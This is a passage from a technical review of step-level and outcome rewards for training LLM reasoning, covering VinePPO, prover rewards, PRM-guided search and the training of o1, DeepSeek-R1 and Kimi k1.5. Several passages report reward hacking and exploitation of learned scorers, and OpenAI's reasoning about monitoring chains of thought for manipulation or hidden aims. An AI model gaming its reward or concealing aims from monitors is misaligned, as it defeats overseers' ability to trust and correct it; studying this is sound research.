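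VinePPO replaces the critic with fresh rollouts. At each step of a solution, the current policy finishes the solution nine times, and the share of successes is the estimated value. A step's advantage is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. The policy does not train on the extra rollouts.

VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods on both GSM8K and MATH, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The rollouts made each round of training up to five times slower for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one. But VinePPO needed far fewer rounds to match PPO's best accuracy, so it got there in about a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one.

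Nine rollouts give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.17, which is larger than the advantage of step 1 in the example. But the estimate is unbiased, so its errors average out over many solutions. Accuracy rose as the researchers increased the number of rollouts from one to three to nine. They also found that most steps in solutions to MATH problems had little or no effect on the chance of success, so a signal that treats all steps alike mostly rewards or penalizes such steps.

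### Progress as measured by another model

Setlur and colleagues also reward the change in the chance of success, which they call progress, but they measure it with a different policy, the prover. The reward for step *a* in state *s* is

*Q*^π(*s*, *a*) + α*A*^μ(*s*, *a*),

where *Q*^π is the policy's own chance of success after the step, *A*^μ is the step's advantage under the prover μ, and α sets the weight given to progress.

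Setlur and colleagues use a separate prover because the policy gradient already contains the policy's own advantages. Adding those again would only multiply the expected update by 1 + α, like a larger learning rate. This argument is about the average update, so it is consistent with the success of VinePPO, which uses only the policy's own advantages but reduces the noise around that average.

A prover has to be neither too weak nor too strong. A prover that always fails sees no difference between a good step and a bad one, and neither does a prover that can succeed from anywhere. The researchers make provers of different strengths by letting the policy try *K* times and keep its best attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*. Applied to the worked example, this gives:

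| Who finishes the solution | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0 |

With four attempts, step 2 still stands out as the worst. With 32 attempts, the prover recovers from step 2 almost every time, and nearly all the blame shifts to step 3. On harder problems, a moderately strong prover can make progress easier to see. If a good step raises the policy's chance of success from 1% to 5%, the best-of-four prover's chance rises from about 4% to 19%.

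According to the theory behind the method, a prover helps more when its advantages vary widely across the steps the policy tends to write, and less when it ranks those steps very differently than the policy does. A weak model can therefore help a stronger one. In reinforcement learning with Google's Gemma 2 models, the two-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both the two- and nine-billion-parameter policies. Policies trained on progress as well as outcomes were over 7% more accurate than those trained with an ORM alone, and learned about six times as efficiently.

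The choice of prover can matter because Setlur and colleagues are trying to reach a good policy with limited training. Jia and colleagues' result, by which any prover's advantages should lead to the same best policy, concerns only the best possible policy. If each step were credited with all the prover's progress that came after it, the prover's estimates would cancel, as in reward shaping, leaving only the final result. The formula above instead credits each step with only its own progress. This rewards a useful early step even in a failed solution, but it also removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

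### The process reward hidden in GRPO

GRPO may assign credit more finely than it appears to. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) considers groups in which several solutions begin with the same tokens. Suppose the first two solutions in the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 share an opening. Each token in that opening receives +1.73 from the first solution and −0.58 from the second, for a total of about +1.15.

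A process reward model could have produced the same update. Half of the solutions with this opening succeeded, so the model would score the opening 0.5. The opening's advantage relative to the group is then (0.5 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +0.58, and counting it once for each of the two solutions gives +1.15 again. Sullivan and Koller prove that this equivalence always holds if the algorithm makes one update per batch and weights all tokens in the group equally. Solutions in the group that share an opening act as rollouts from it.

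If no solutions overlap, the hidden process reward is the same as an outcome reward. In two training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers found some overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six solutions, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. This test is easy to pass, because two solutions overlap even if they share only their first word. The overlaps grew during training as the model's solutions became more alike. After two solutions diverge, however, each later token is again rewarded only for the final result, and in long solutions the important steps may all come after that point.

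Sullivan and Koller also describe what they consider a flaw in GRPO. Suppose three solutions in a group of six share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The opening's average of 0.33 is below the group's average of 0.42, so GRPO makes it less likely, even though the best solution begins with it. The lower average correctly reflects how the policy performs now, but the update could stop the model from learning the better continuation. Their modified algorithm divides each token's update by the number of solutions that share the token. It beat ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, but the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and many of the differences were within the margins of error.

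### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

Outcome rewards can also teach a model to judge steps it didn't write. An early sign of this was the ORM that agreed with step labels better than with its own training labels. *AutoPSV* (2024) uses such a model to label steps. It trains a verifier on outcomes, treats the verifier's score for a partial solution as an estimate of eventual success, and marks a step as an error when the score drops far enough.

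*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* shows that a verifier trained only on outcome labels learns to find the first error in a solution much better if it reasons in writing first. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests this skill. The AutoPSV method reached 45.3 with a similar model and 197,000 solutions. In a comparison using the same model, training improved the score by 13.9 points with reasoning but only 0.7 points when the verifier output its labels without any.

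The gain does not seem to come from better problem-solving. The same starting model, trained instead to solve mathematics problems, became slightly worse at finding errors. Two annotators with doctoral-level training checked 60 solutions and judged that the outcome-trained verifier had found the first error in 47 and explained it correctly in 38.

The paper explains the effect with a bound from information theory. Let *Z* be the verifier's written reasoning, *Y* the true step labels, *D* the true outcome and *R* what the model has worked out before it starts writing. Then

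*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*_b(*P*_e) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

The left side is how much information the reasoning must contain about the steps. The terms on the right are the uncertainty about the outcome before the reasoning starts, the uncertainty implied by the verifier's error rate *P*_e, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. If these are 1 bit, 0.47 bits (an error rate of 10%) and 0.2 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits about the steps. The bound does not guarantee that the verifier will write that information down as correct labels.

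The training can fail in four ways:

- **Shortcuts:** the model can guess the outcome without checking the steps.
- **Poor training:** the model does not get better at predicting outcomes.
- **A loose link between steps and outcomes:** correct steps do not settle whether the task succeeds.
- **A weak starting model:** it cannot express useful checks in its reasoning.

An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined. The researchers think it had learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the mistake. A version first trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved at both. In tasks where an AI agent uses tools over several turns, average accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, and then none of the steps it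 took is clearly wrong.

### Useful steps and valid steps

Apart from those verifiers' step labels, everything in these methods measures whether a step is useful, in the sense of raising the chance of success, and not whether it is valid. The bird and mask problems contain all four combinations:

| Step | Valid | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| The bird flies 10 × 30 = 300 miles south | yes | yes |
| The bird flies for 17 hours in total | yes | no |
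| There are "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 masks | no | yes |
| The homes are 300 + 36 + 110 = 446 miles apart | no | no |

Setlur and colleagues deliberately reward steps for their usefulness. They argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps while it searches for an answer, and that penalising those steps could make it worse at solving problems. This standard is reasonable if only the answer matters, but it is a poor one for someone who wants to rely on the argument, as with a proof, or who hopes that rewarding steps will keep a system's methods acceptable.

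The two standards can disagree however accurate the credit assignment is. Suppose the model in the mask problem would finish correctly 90% of the time after its true first line, and almost always after its false second line. The second line's advantage is then about +0.1, the same as the good first step's in the worked example. An algorithm that estimated advantages perfectly would make the model more likely to write the false line again.

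## Using step scores to choose among candidate solutions

When developers use step scores only to choose among a policy's attempts, the policy doesn't change, so any improvement must come from the extra computation used on each problem.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Best-of-*N* takes *N* finished solutions and a score for each, and returns the solution with the highest score. Majority voting needs no scores and returns the most common final answer. Reward-weighted voting combines the two. It adds up the scores of all the solutions that share an answer,

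total for answer *f* = Σ *r*(*y*ᵢ), over every solution *y*ᵢ that ends in *f*,

picks the answer with the largest total, and returns the highest-scoring solution that reached it.

In the bird problem, where the right answer is 374 miles, six solutions might get these hypothetical scores:

| Answer | Method | Scores | Votes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | adds all three flights | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 0.7 |
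| 374 | subtracts the northward flight | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 410 | ignores the northward flight | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Majority voting picks 446, and best-of-*N* picks 410 because the reward model overrated one solution. Only the weighted vote picks the correct answer, 374. Weighted voting can still fail if a wrong answer is common enough, since eight solutions that reach it and score 0.2 each would give it a total of 1.6.

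Uesato and colleagues found that weighted voting lowered final-answer error by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scoring solution. Weighted voting only works when a program can tell that two answers are the same, so it can't be used for proofs. There, developers have to rely on the scores alone, and good scores can take a lot of computation. DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, checks each of its many candidate proofs 64 times, according to *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

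### Choosing among unfinished solutions

All of these procedures need at most one number per solution, which an outcome reward model can supply. Step scores are also available while a solution is being written, so developers can drop weak attempts early and use the computation elsewhere.

Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, measured how many tokens are saved by abandoning low-scoring solutions early. They started 64 solutions per problem, paused each one after 2,048 tokens, and finished only the eight with the highest scores. On AIME 2024, a small reasoning model needed about 782,000 tokens per problem to finish all 64 solutions. Writing the 64 openings took about 131,000 tokens and finishing eight of them took another 73,000, which is 74% fewer in total.

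Beam search makes a cut like this after every step. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, used this version:

1. The policy writes *N* possible first steps.
2. The PRM scores each one.
3. The search keeps the *N*/*M* candidates with the highest scores.
4. The policy writes *M* different next steps for each survivor, which brings the number of candidates back to *N*.
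5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are finished, and a weighted vote picks the answer.

With *N* = 16 and *M* = 4, four partial solutions survive each round.

Lookahead search is meant to make step scores more accurate. The policy continues the solution for up to *k* steps past the step being scored, and the PRM's score at the end of that continuation becomes the step's score. This takes about *N* × (*k* + 1) samples, so a search that looks three steps ahead can consider only a quarter as many candidates as a search without lookahead that uses the same number of samples.

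Neither method can return to a partial solution it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search can, because it keeps every partial solution in a branching tree. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, describe four phases, which repeat until the budget runs out:

1. **Select:** follow the tree to an unexpanded partial solution, favouring branches that have scored well but sometimes trying neglected ones.
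2. **Expand:** have the policy write several next steps from there.
3. **Roll out:** have the policy finish the solution.
4. **Backpropagate:** score the finished solution and update the average score of every step that led to it.

### Which searches helped

In preliminary experiments, Uesato and colleagues used a reward model to choose after every step instead of among finished solutions, and final-answer error rose by one to two percentage points.

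Snell and colleagues found that the best search method depends on the problem's difficulty and the computation budget. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH problems, with a PRM trained on rollout labels, and sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them. Beam search clearly beat best-of-*N* when the budget was small, but often fell behind it as the budget grew towards 256 solutions. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse with more computation. On the next two, it was consistently better than best-of-*N*, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same budget.

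Choosing the best method for each difficulty level roughly matched best-of-*N* with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. This figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty. The researchers estimated it from 2,048 solutions per problem, eight times the largest budget they tested.

Later comparisons disagree about which method works best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also found that the best method depends on the policy, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem. With well-chosen methods, a one-billion-parameter model beat one with 405 billion parameters on MATH problems. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) ranks tree search first when computation is plentiful, followed by beam search, best-of-*N* and majority voting. It puts best-of-*N* ahead when computation is limited.

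Cinquin and colleagues found no significant benefit from either kind of search on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and Qwen's own PRM:

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Best of 8 | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |

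Tree search averaged lower than best-of-8 only because of one dataset, MMLU-STEM, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that dataset, tree search would lead by 73.0% to 72.6%, a tiny gain for eleven times as many tokens.

### How search fails

In a larger search, scoring errors are more likely to affect which solution is chosen. If a PRM gives a top score to one in every hundred wrong solutions, the chance of at least one such solution is 8% among eight wrong solutions, 47% among 64, and 92% among 256. When one appears, best-of-*N* will tend to pick it. Beam search is more vulnerable to scoring errors because it uses the scores at every step, so an error also affects what the policy writes next.

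Snell and colleagues saw this kind of over-optimisation. Some of their searches produced solutions that the PRM rated highly but that ended in repetitive steps with little content, or were only one or two steps long. Over-optimisation may also explain why lookahead, which optimises the score most strongly, did worst.

A scorer is easier to exploit when the solutions it scores are unlike its training data. Snell and colleagues first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, which contains solutions from a GPT-4 model. They found that even best-of-*N* exploited the PRM's mistakes on solutions from PaLM 2. Lightman and colleagues' PRM, whose lead grew with the number of candidates, scored solutions from the same model family that had produced its training solutions.

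Search can also discard the partial solutions that would have succeeded. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with simply sampling independent solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right. The table gives beam search's lead or deficit in percentage points for a seven-billion-parameter model on MATH, where level 5 is the hardest:

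| Problems | Outcome-trained scorer, 1 solution | Outcome-trained scorer, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Beam search helped when it produced one solution, but with 32 it did much worse than independent sampling, especially on hard and unfamiliar problems. It had a larger budget, since the policy generated eight candidates at each step for every one the search kept. However, coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, favours independent sampling because solutions that share an opening tend to fail together. Coverage also assumes that someone can recognise the right solution.

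To find the cause, Yu and colleagues used rollouts to identify which partial solutions could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the policy had written a promising partial solution at some step, but the scorer had ranked it too low to be kept. Choosing which partial solutions to keep partly at random, with higher-scored ones more likely to be chosen, retained a promising one up to 12 percentage points more often. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (2026) describes the same danger in tree search, where aggressive pruning can remove the alternatives needed to recover from an early error.

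Early steps are particularly hard to score. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between PRM scores and correct answers was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search has to use the less reliable early scores to choose which partial solutions to continue, whereas best-of-*N* can use the later scores because it chooses among finished solutions.

Poor search results can come from the rule for choosing branches as well as from the scorer. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) used a tree search modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, with an older seven-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.7% to 53.6% when they roughly doubled the budget, because the search kept returning to a few branches. They replaced the selection rule with one that divides the budget equally among the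 candidates, drops the worse half, and repeats. With the same model and scorer, accuracy at the larger budget rose to 58.4%. Best-of-32 scored 53.4% but used far fewer tokens.

### Models that already reason at length

A modern reasoning model tries alternatives and corrects itself within a single solution, so an outside search may help less. Its solutions are also very long and hard to divide into steps. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored blocks of 4,096 tokens instead of steps. They trained a scorer to predict, from any point in a solution, the chance of reaching a right answer, and used it in a beam search with small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

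Each method had the same generation budget, and the scorer added less than 1% to the computation. On four sets of competition problems, with a budget of 256 solutions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 39.7% with majority voting, 43.2% with a weighted vote and 45.7% with search. Of the 6-point gain over majority voting, 3.5 points came from scoring finished solutions and 2.5 from search. With the two older PRMs tested, Math-Shepherd's and Qwen's, search gained only 0.4 points over a weighted vote, well within the margins of error.

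Search also helped larger models. It beat majority voting by 5.9 points with a seven-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. But the 14-billion-parameter model did worse with search on AIME 2025, scoring 59.6% instead of 67.0%.

*Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) tested stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but only on finished solutions. With 64 solutions per problem, best-of-*N* with a 72-billion-parameter PRM had the same accuracy as majority voting for both models on all three competitions tested. Both methods left room for improvement on AIME 2025, where QwQ-32B produced at least one right solution for 93.3% of the problems, but each method picked a right one for only 76.7%.

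The models did slightly better when they scored their own solutions, gaining only one or two problems per competition. They also approved too many wrong solutions to hard problems. QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions to one problem, but only two of those 55 were correct.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found that wider beams lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and did not help GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. But the search kept the text to which the model itself assigned the highest probability, so the result is weak evidence about searches guided by a process reward model (PRM).

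Another approach uses step scores to decide which finished solutions to rewrite. *PRISM* (2026) starts with ten solutions and revises them over five rounds, duplicating those with high scores and usually rejecting revisions that lower the score. The PRM is the same model with instructions to check each step. The paper compares this with Recursive Self-Aggregation, which repeatedly merges groups of solutions into new ones without using a PRM. Both used GPT-OSS-20B on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions:

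| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.7% | 58.9% | 65.8% | $0.87 |
| Weighted vote | 77.8% | 59.7% | 64.7% | $1.01 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 87.8% | 77.8% | 68.6% | $4.03 |
| PRISM | 90.0% | 75.4% | 71.4% | $6.76 |

Adding step scores to a vote barely improved the results. PRISM did much better, but it cost nearly eight times as much as majority voting, and Recursive Self-Aggregation achieved most of PRISM's gain for less money. The comparison doesn't show how well voting would do, with or without step scores, on PRISM's budget.

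With a fixed compute budget, the clearest gains come from discarding weak candidates once, early on. Bi and colleagues' method raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 84% to nearly 90% with the same budget. The choice of scorer mattered. When the researchers kept eight of 64 solutions, those chosen by their scorer were right 75.4% of the time, compared with 71.0% for all 64. Those chosen by a separate judging model were right only 69.2% of the time, worse than discarding solutions at random.

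Their scorer takes the reasoning model's internal state as input instead of its text, and learns from the success rate of 32 rollouts from each opening. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) also scores internal states, but avoids the rollouts by labelling every step with the result of the whole solution. Because internal states differ between models, developers would have to train a new scorer of this kind for each model.

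## Why reasoning models came to be trained on results

In May 2023, when OpenAI announced its success with process supervision, rewarding a policy for each correct step seemed the obvious next move. By January 2025, two Chinese developers had matched OpenAI's first reasoning model by training mainly on final answers. OpenAI had changed direction early, finding a way to train reasoning models without labels for each step at about the time it was promoting them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first results to convince the company it could scale up reasoning models came in mid-2023, from a project called RLSlow.

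### What OpenAI has disclosed about o1

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. In its announcement, OpenAI said a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. It reported that performance kept improving with more of this training, but it did not describe the reward.

OpenAI described one kind of reward it was avoiding when it explained why it hid o1's reasoning from users, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. The company hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating users, so it could not train the reasoning to comply with policies or please people. OpenAI did not say in that explanation whether it rewarded steps for being mathematically correct.

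Pachocki describes optimising the outcomes of reasoning, and writes that OpenAI has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process" since o1-preview. He argues that a model trained this way has no direct incentive to hide bad aims in its reasoning. OpenAI was now leaving reasoning steps unsupervised for the sake of safety, which was also Ought's reason for wanting developers to supervise them.

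OpenAI has not published o1's reward function, its training data or a comparison with a policy trained on step scores. It also has not said whether it used a PRM to help select training examples. So o1 gives little evidence about why outcome training worked.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek published much more. Its R1-Zero model earned rewards only for using the required format and for giving correct answers, which programs checked in mathematics and coding.

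Each update used 16 solutions to each of 32 problems. Over 10,400 updates, the model generated about 5.3 million solutions, roughly 70 times as many as people labelled for PRM800K. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the most common answer among 16 solutions was used. On the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The run took 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000.

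DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage of training a model to imitate worked solutions because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. During training, words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after update 8,000. At update 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum length of a solution, and both accuracy and length jumped. The reward may have encouraged the model to reconsider its work, but the model also needed a high enough length limit to do so.

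### The full recipe was not purely outcome-based

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek first had annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model rewrote more examples in the same way, people checked them, and the new model learned to imitate several thousand of the results. DeepSeek then used several rewards:

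| Reward | What it judged |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | the final answer, or the code's test results |
| Format | the required layout |
| Language consistency | the written reasoning |
| Helpfulness | the final summary only |
| Harmlessness | the written reasoning and the summary |

The harmlessness reward came from a model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. This reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer because harmful content could appear in either. The language reward favoured reasoning in a single language.

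Between two rounds of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also trained R1 on about 600,000 reasoning examples. It kept only solutions with correct answers and discarded any whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. For some problems, another model judged whether the answer was correct. The sample prompt for this judge in *DeepSeek-R1* defines a correct answer as one that matches the reference "in both reasoning process and final conclusion", so the filter could reject a solution with a correct final answer because of its reasoning.

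Most of this supervision concerned style and safety, and none of the rewards in the table scored each step for validity. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly better than R1-Zero. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it solved 34.4% of the hard problems, compared with 17.1% for R1-Zero. The human-edited reasoning evidently did not prevent good results, although the extra training on answers may account for much of the gain.

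### DeepSeek's reasons for rejecting PRMs

The paper's supplement has a section on unsuccessful attempts, which gives three reasons why PRMs did not work well in training:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people cannot label enough steps.
3. A learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

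DeepSeek found process reward models (PRMs) useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but in its reinforcement learning experiments the benefits were small compared with the extra computation. It gave no figures for these experiments and cautioned that its failures did not prove the method cannot work.

Independent research supports the first two reasons. Researchers who scored the long solutions of reasoning models gave up on dividing them into steps and used blocks of 4,096 tokens instead. The Qwen team found that PRMs trained on rollout labels were poor at finding errors in olympiad problems.

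The claim that PRMs "inevitably" lead to reward hacking is harder to defend. DeepSeek documents reward hacking in detail only for its helpfulness reward model, which scored the final summary and not the reasoning. As training continued, R1's scores from that model rose while its performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final round. The reward hacking shows that a model of R1's size can exploit a learned scorer, but this scorer was not a PRM.

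DeepSeek also tried training a model with Monte Carlo tree search. The model split its reasoning into marked steps, a value model guided the search for answers, and both models then trained on the solutions the search found. But there are far more possible continuations of a text than moves in a chess position. When the researchers limited how far each branch could expand, the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also difficult to improve, so repeating the cycle did not produce the steady gains that game-playing programs had achieved.

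### Why the first wrong step is a poor label

A PRM that learned from first-mistake labels is badly suited to a model that corrects itself. Suppose a reasoning model makes the usual mistake in the bird problem, notices it and recovers. It had a 70% chance of success at the start, and the other chances below are also hypothetical:

| Line of the solution | First-mistake label | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
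|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the three distances | correct | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Adds them: 300 + 36 + 110 = 446 | incorrect | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| "Wait, the second flight was north" | incorrect | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Subtracts: 300 − 36 + 110 = 374 | incorrect | 1.0 | +0.1 |

The third line is the most useful in the solution, but the rule that Uesato and colleagues used marks it incorrect because it follows a mistake. Labellers for PRM800K usually stopped at the first negative step, so a PRM trained on that data would have had few examples of recovery from a mistake. If developers used such labels as rewards, a model would earn nothing for correcting its mistakes. It would earn more by avoiding risky ideas, even on problems where nobody finds the right approach on the first try.

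An outcome reward credits the whole solution, including the correction. It also credits the bad addition, but such errors in credit average out over many attempts.

In *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI suggest that even an accurate estimate of each step's value could do harm. Such an estimate would penalise the second line in the example, but they argue that a model needs to take wrong turns to learn how to recover from them.

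A weakness of this argument is that an outcome reward, averaged over many solutions, also makes the second line less likely, by the same amount as an accurate value estimate would. The two signals favour the same steps but differ in how noisy they are. The concern makes more sense for the value estimates that developers actually have, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's critic could barely rank the next steps. Training improved when they replaced the critic with better estimates, though on shorter solutions than those of reasoning models. The Kimi Team offered its idea as a hypothesis and did not test it against a run with a value network.

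### How Kimi k1.5 was rewarded

Kimi k1.5 appeared in the same month as R1 and scored 77.5% on AIME. Its developers used no PRM, value network or tree search. A solution earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward that depended on length. For a correct solution, the length reward was

0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest),

where the shortest and longest solutions came from the same group of attempts. If lengths ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a correct solution of 2,000 tokens would earn an extra 0.25, and one of 5,000 would lose 0.5. Wrong solutions could lose reward for being long but could not gain any for being short.

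DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero, but the Kimi Team used one to check mathematical answers, because the same answer can be written in many forms. The team chose a model that reasoned before giving its verdict. In manual checks, it was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% for a model that gave its verdict directly. Both models compared an answer with a known one, which is much easier than judging a step in an unfamiliar argument.

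The team also removed problems where a correct answer was weak evidence of good reasoning. It excluded proofs, multiple-choice questions and true-or-false questions. It then asked a model to guess the answers to the remaining questions without reasoning, and discarded any that the model got right within eight tries. A question that the model had a 10% chance of guessing on each try would have a 57% chance of being removed.

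### Weighing the explanations

Neither DeepSeek nor the Kimi Team published a full-scale training run that replaced answer checks with step scores and kept everything else the same. Smaller experiments support some of the common explanations for training on results, while others rest mostly on developers' reports.

Programs can check some results exactly and with little compute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names these verifiable rewards as one reason that reinforcement learning became central to o1, R1 and Kimi k1.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a program avoids the errors of a reward model, although the model being trained can still learn to pass weak tests with incorrect code. R1-Zero shows that such checks can be enough to train a strong reasoning model. They take work to set up. DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generated tests for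 thousands of contest problems, used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that exposed wrong submissions. Once the tests existed, checking millions of solutions took very little compute.

**Stronger base models.** A model learns nothing from an outcome reward when all its attempts fail. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. If it solves the problem 15% of the time, 93% of groups will. DeepSeek first tried models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on AIME, while models of 32 billion or more improved substantially. These results come from a series of development runs, not a controlled ablation.

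Knowledge of mathematics can apparently make up for some of a model's lack of size. DeepSeek later used much the same training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen had trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out before o1, so its training data could not have included o1's outputs. Imitation worked better still for small models. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% after reinforcement learning on outcomes and 72.6% after imitating solutions generated with R1.

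**Exploitation of the scorer.** DeepSeek's claim about PRMs is a developer's report, but smaller experiments support it. Setlur and colleagues saw a policy learn to rephrase the question when they based its step rewards on a strong model's success rates. Gan and colleagues found that training with an ordinary PRM made a policy slightly worse. In both cases, calculating step rewards differently improved results, so these experiments are evidence against particular PRMs, not against step rewards in general. The problem is likely to be worse at R1's scale, because the policy has millions of attempts to find the scorer's mistakes and its solutions become less like those the scorer learned from.

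DeepSeek reports that the extra computation needed to score reasoning steps outweighed the benefit, but gives no figures for either. Scoring a finished solution can take little computation, since a classifier needs only one pass. Most of the extra work probably comes from collecting new labels and retraining the scorer as the model being trained changes. A team that can already get large gains from a program that checks answers has little reason to do this extra work.

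Of these explanations, freedom to backtrack has the weakest support as a reason to prefer outcome rewards. R1-Zero learned to reconsider its work without step rewards, but nobody trained a matching model with step rewards to see whether it would do the same. R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" also increased at around the time the researchers allowed longer solutions. The case against first-mistake labels is much stronger, because they penalise corrections by definition, and Gan and colleagues found that a process reward model trained on such labels did worse than chance at choosing among a reasoning model's solutions.

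Training on results seems to have succeeded when it did mainly because base models were strong and checking results took few resources. Developers who had a working method did not add a PRM because of the risk of exploitation and the resources needed for retraining.

### Training in 2026

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls training on verifiable rewards the dominant approach for large reasoning models. Developers have also extended reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model trained on both verifiable rewards and its own judgments of its outputs against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K2's 2.8-trillion-parameter successor was trained with reinforcement learning on general, coding and agent tasks, with several settings for how much the model should reason.

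*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes in more detail how a leading open-weight developer currently trains its models. DeepSeek first uses GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming. Programs and tests provide the reward where answers are easy to check. For other tasks, the model being trained scores attempts against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its scoring along with its other work. DeepSeek uses different length penalties to produce specialists that reason briefly or at length.

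DeepSeek then combines more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, which replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model. The new model, called the student, writes its own solutions, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the specialists. The loss is

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *D*_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ),

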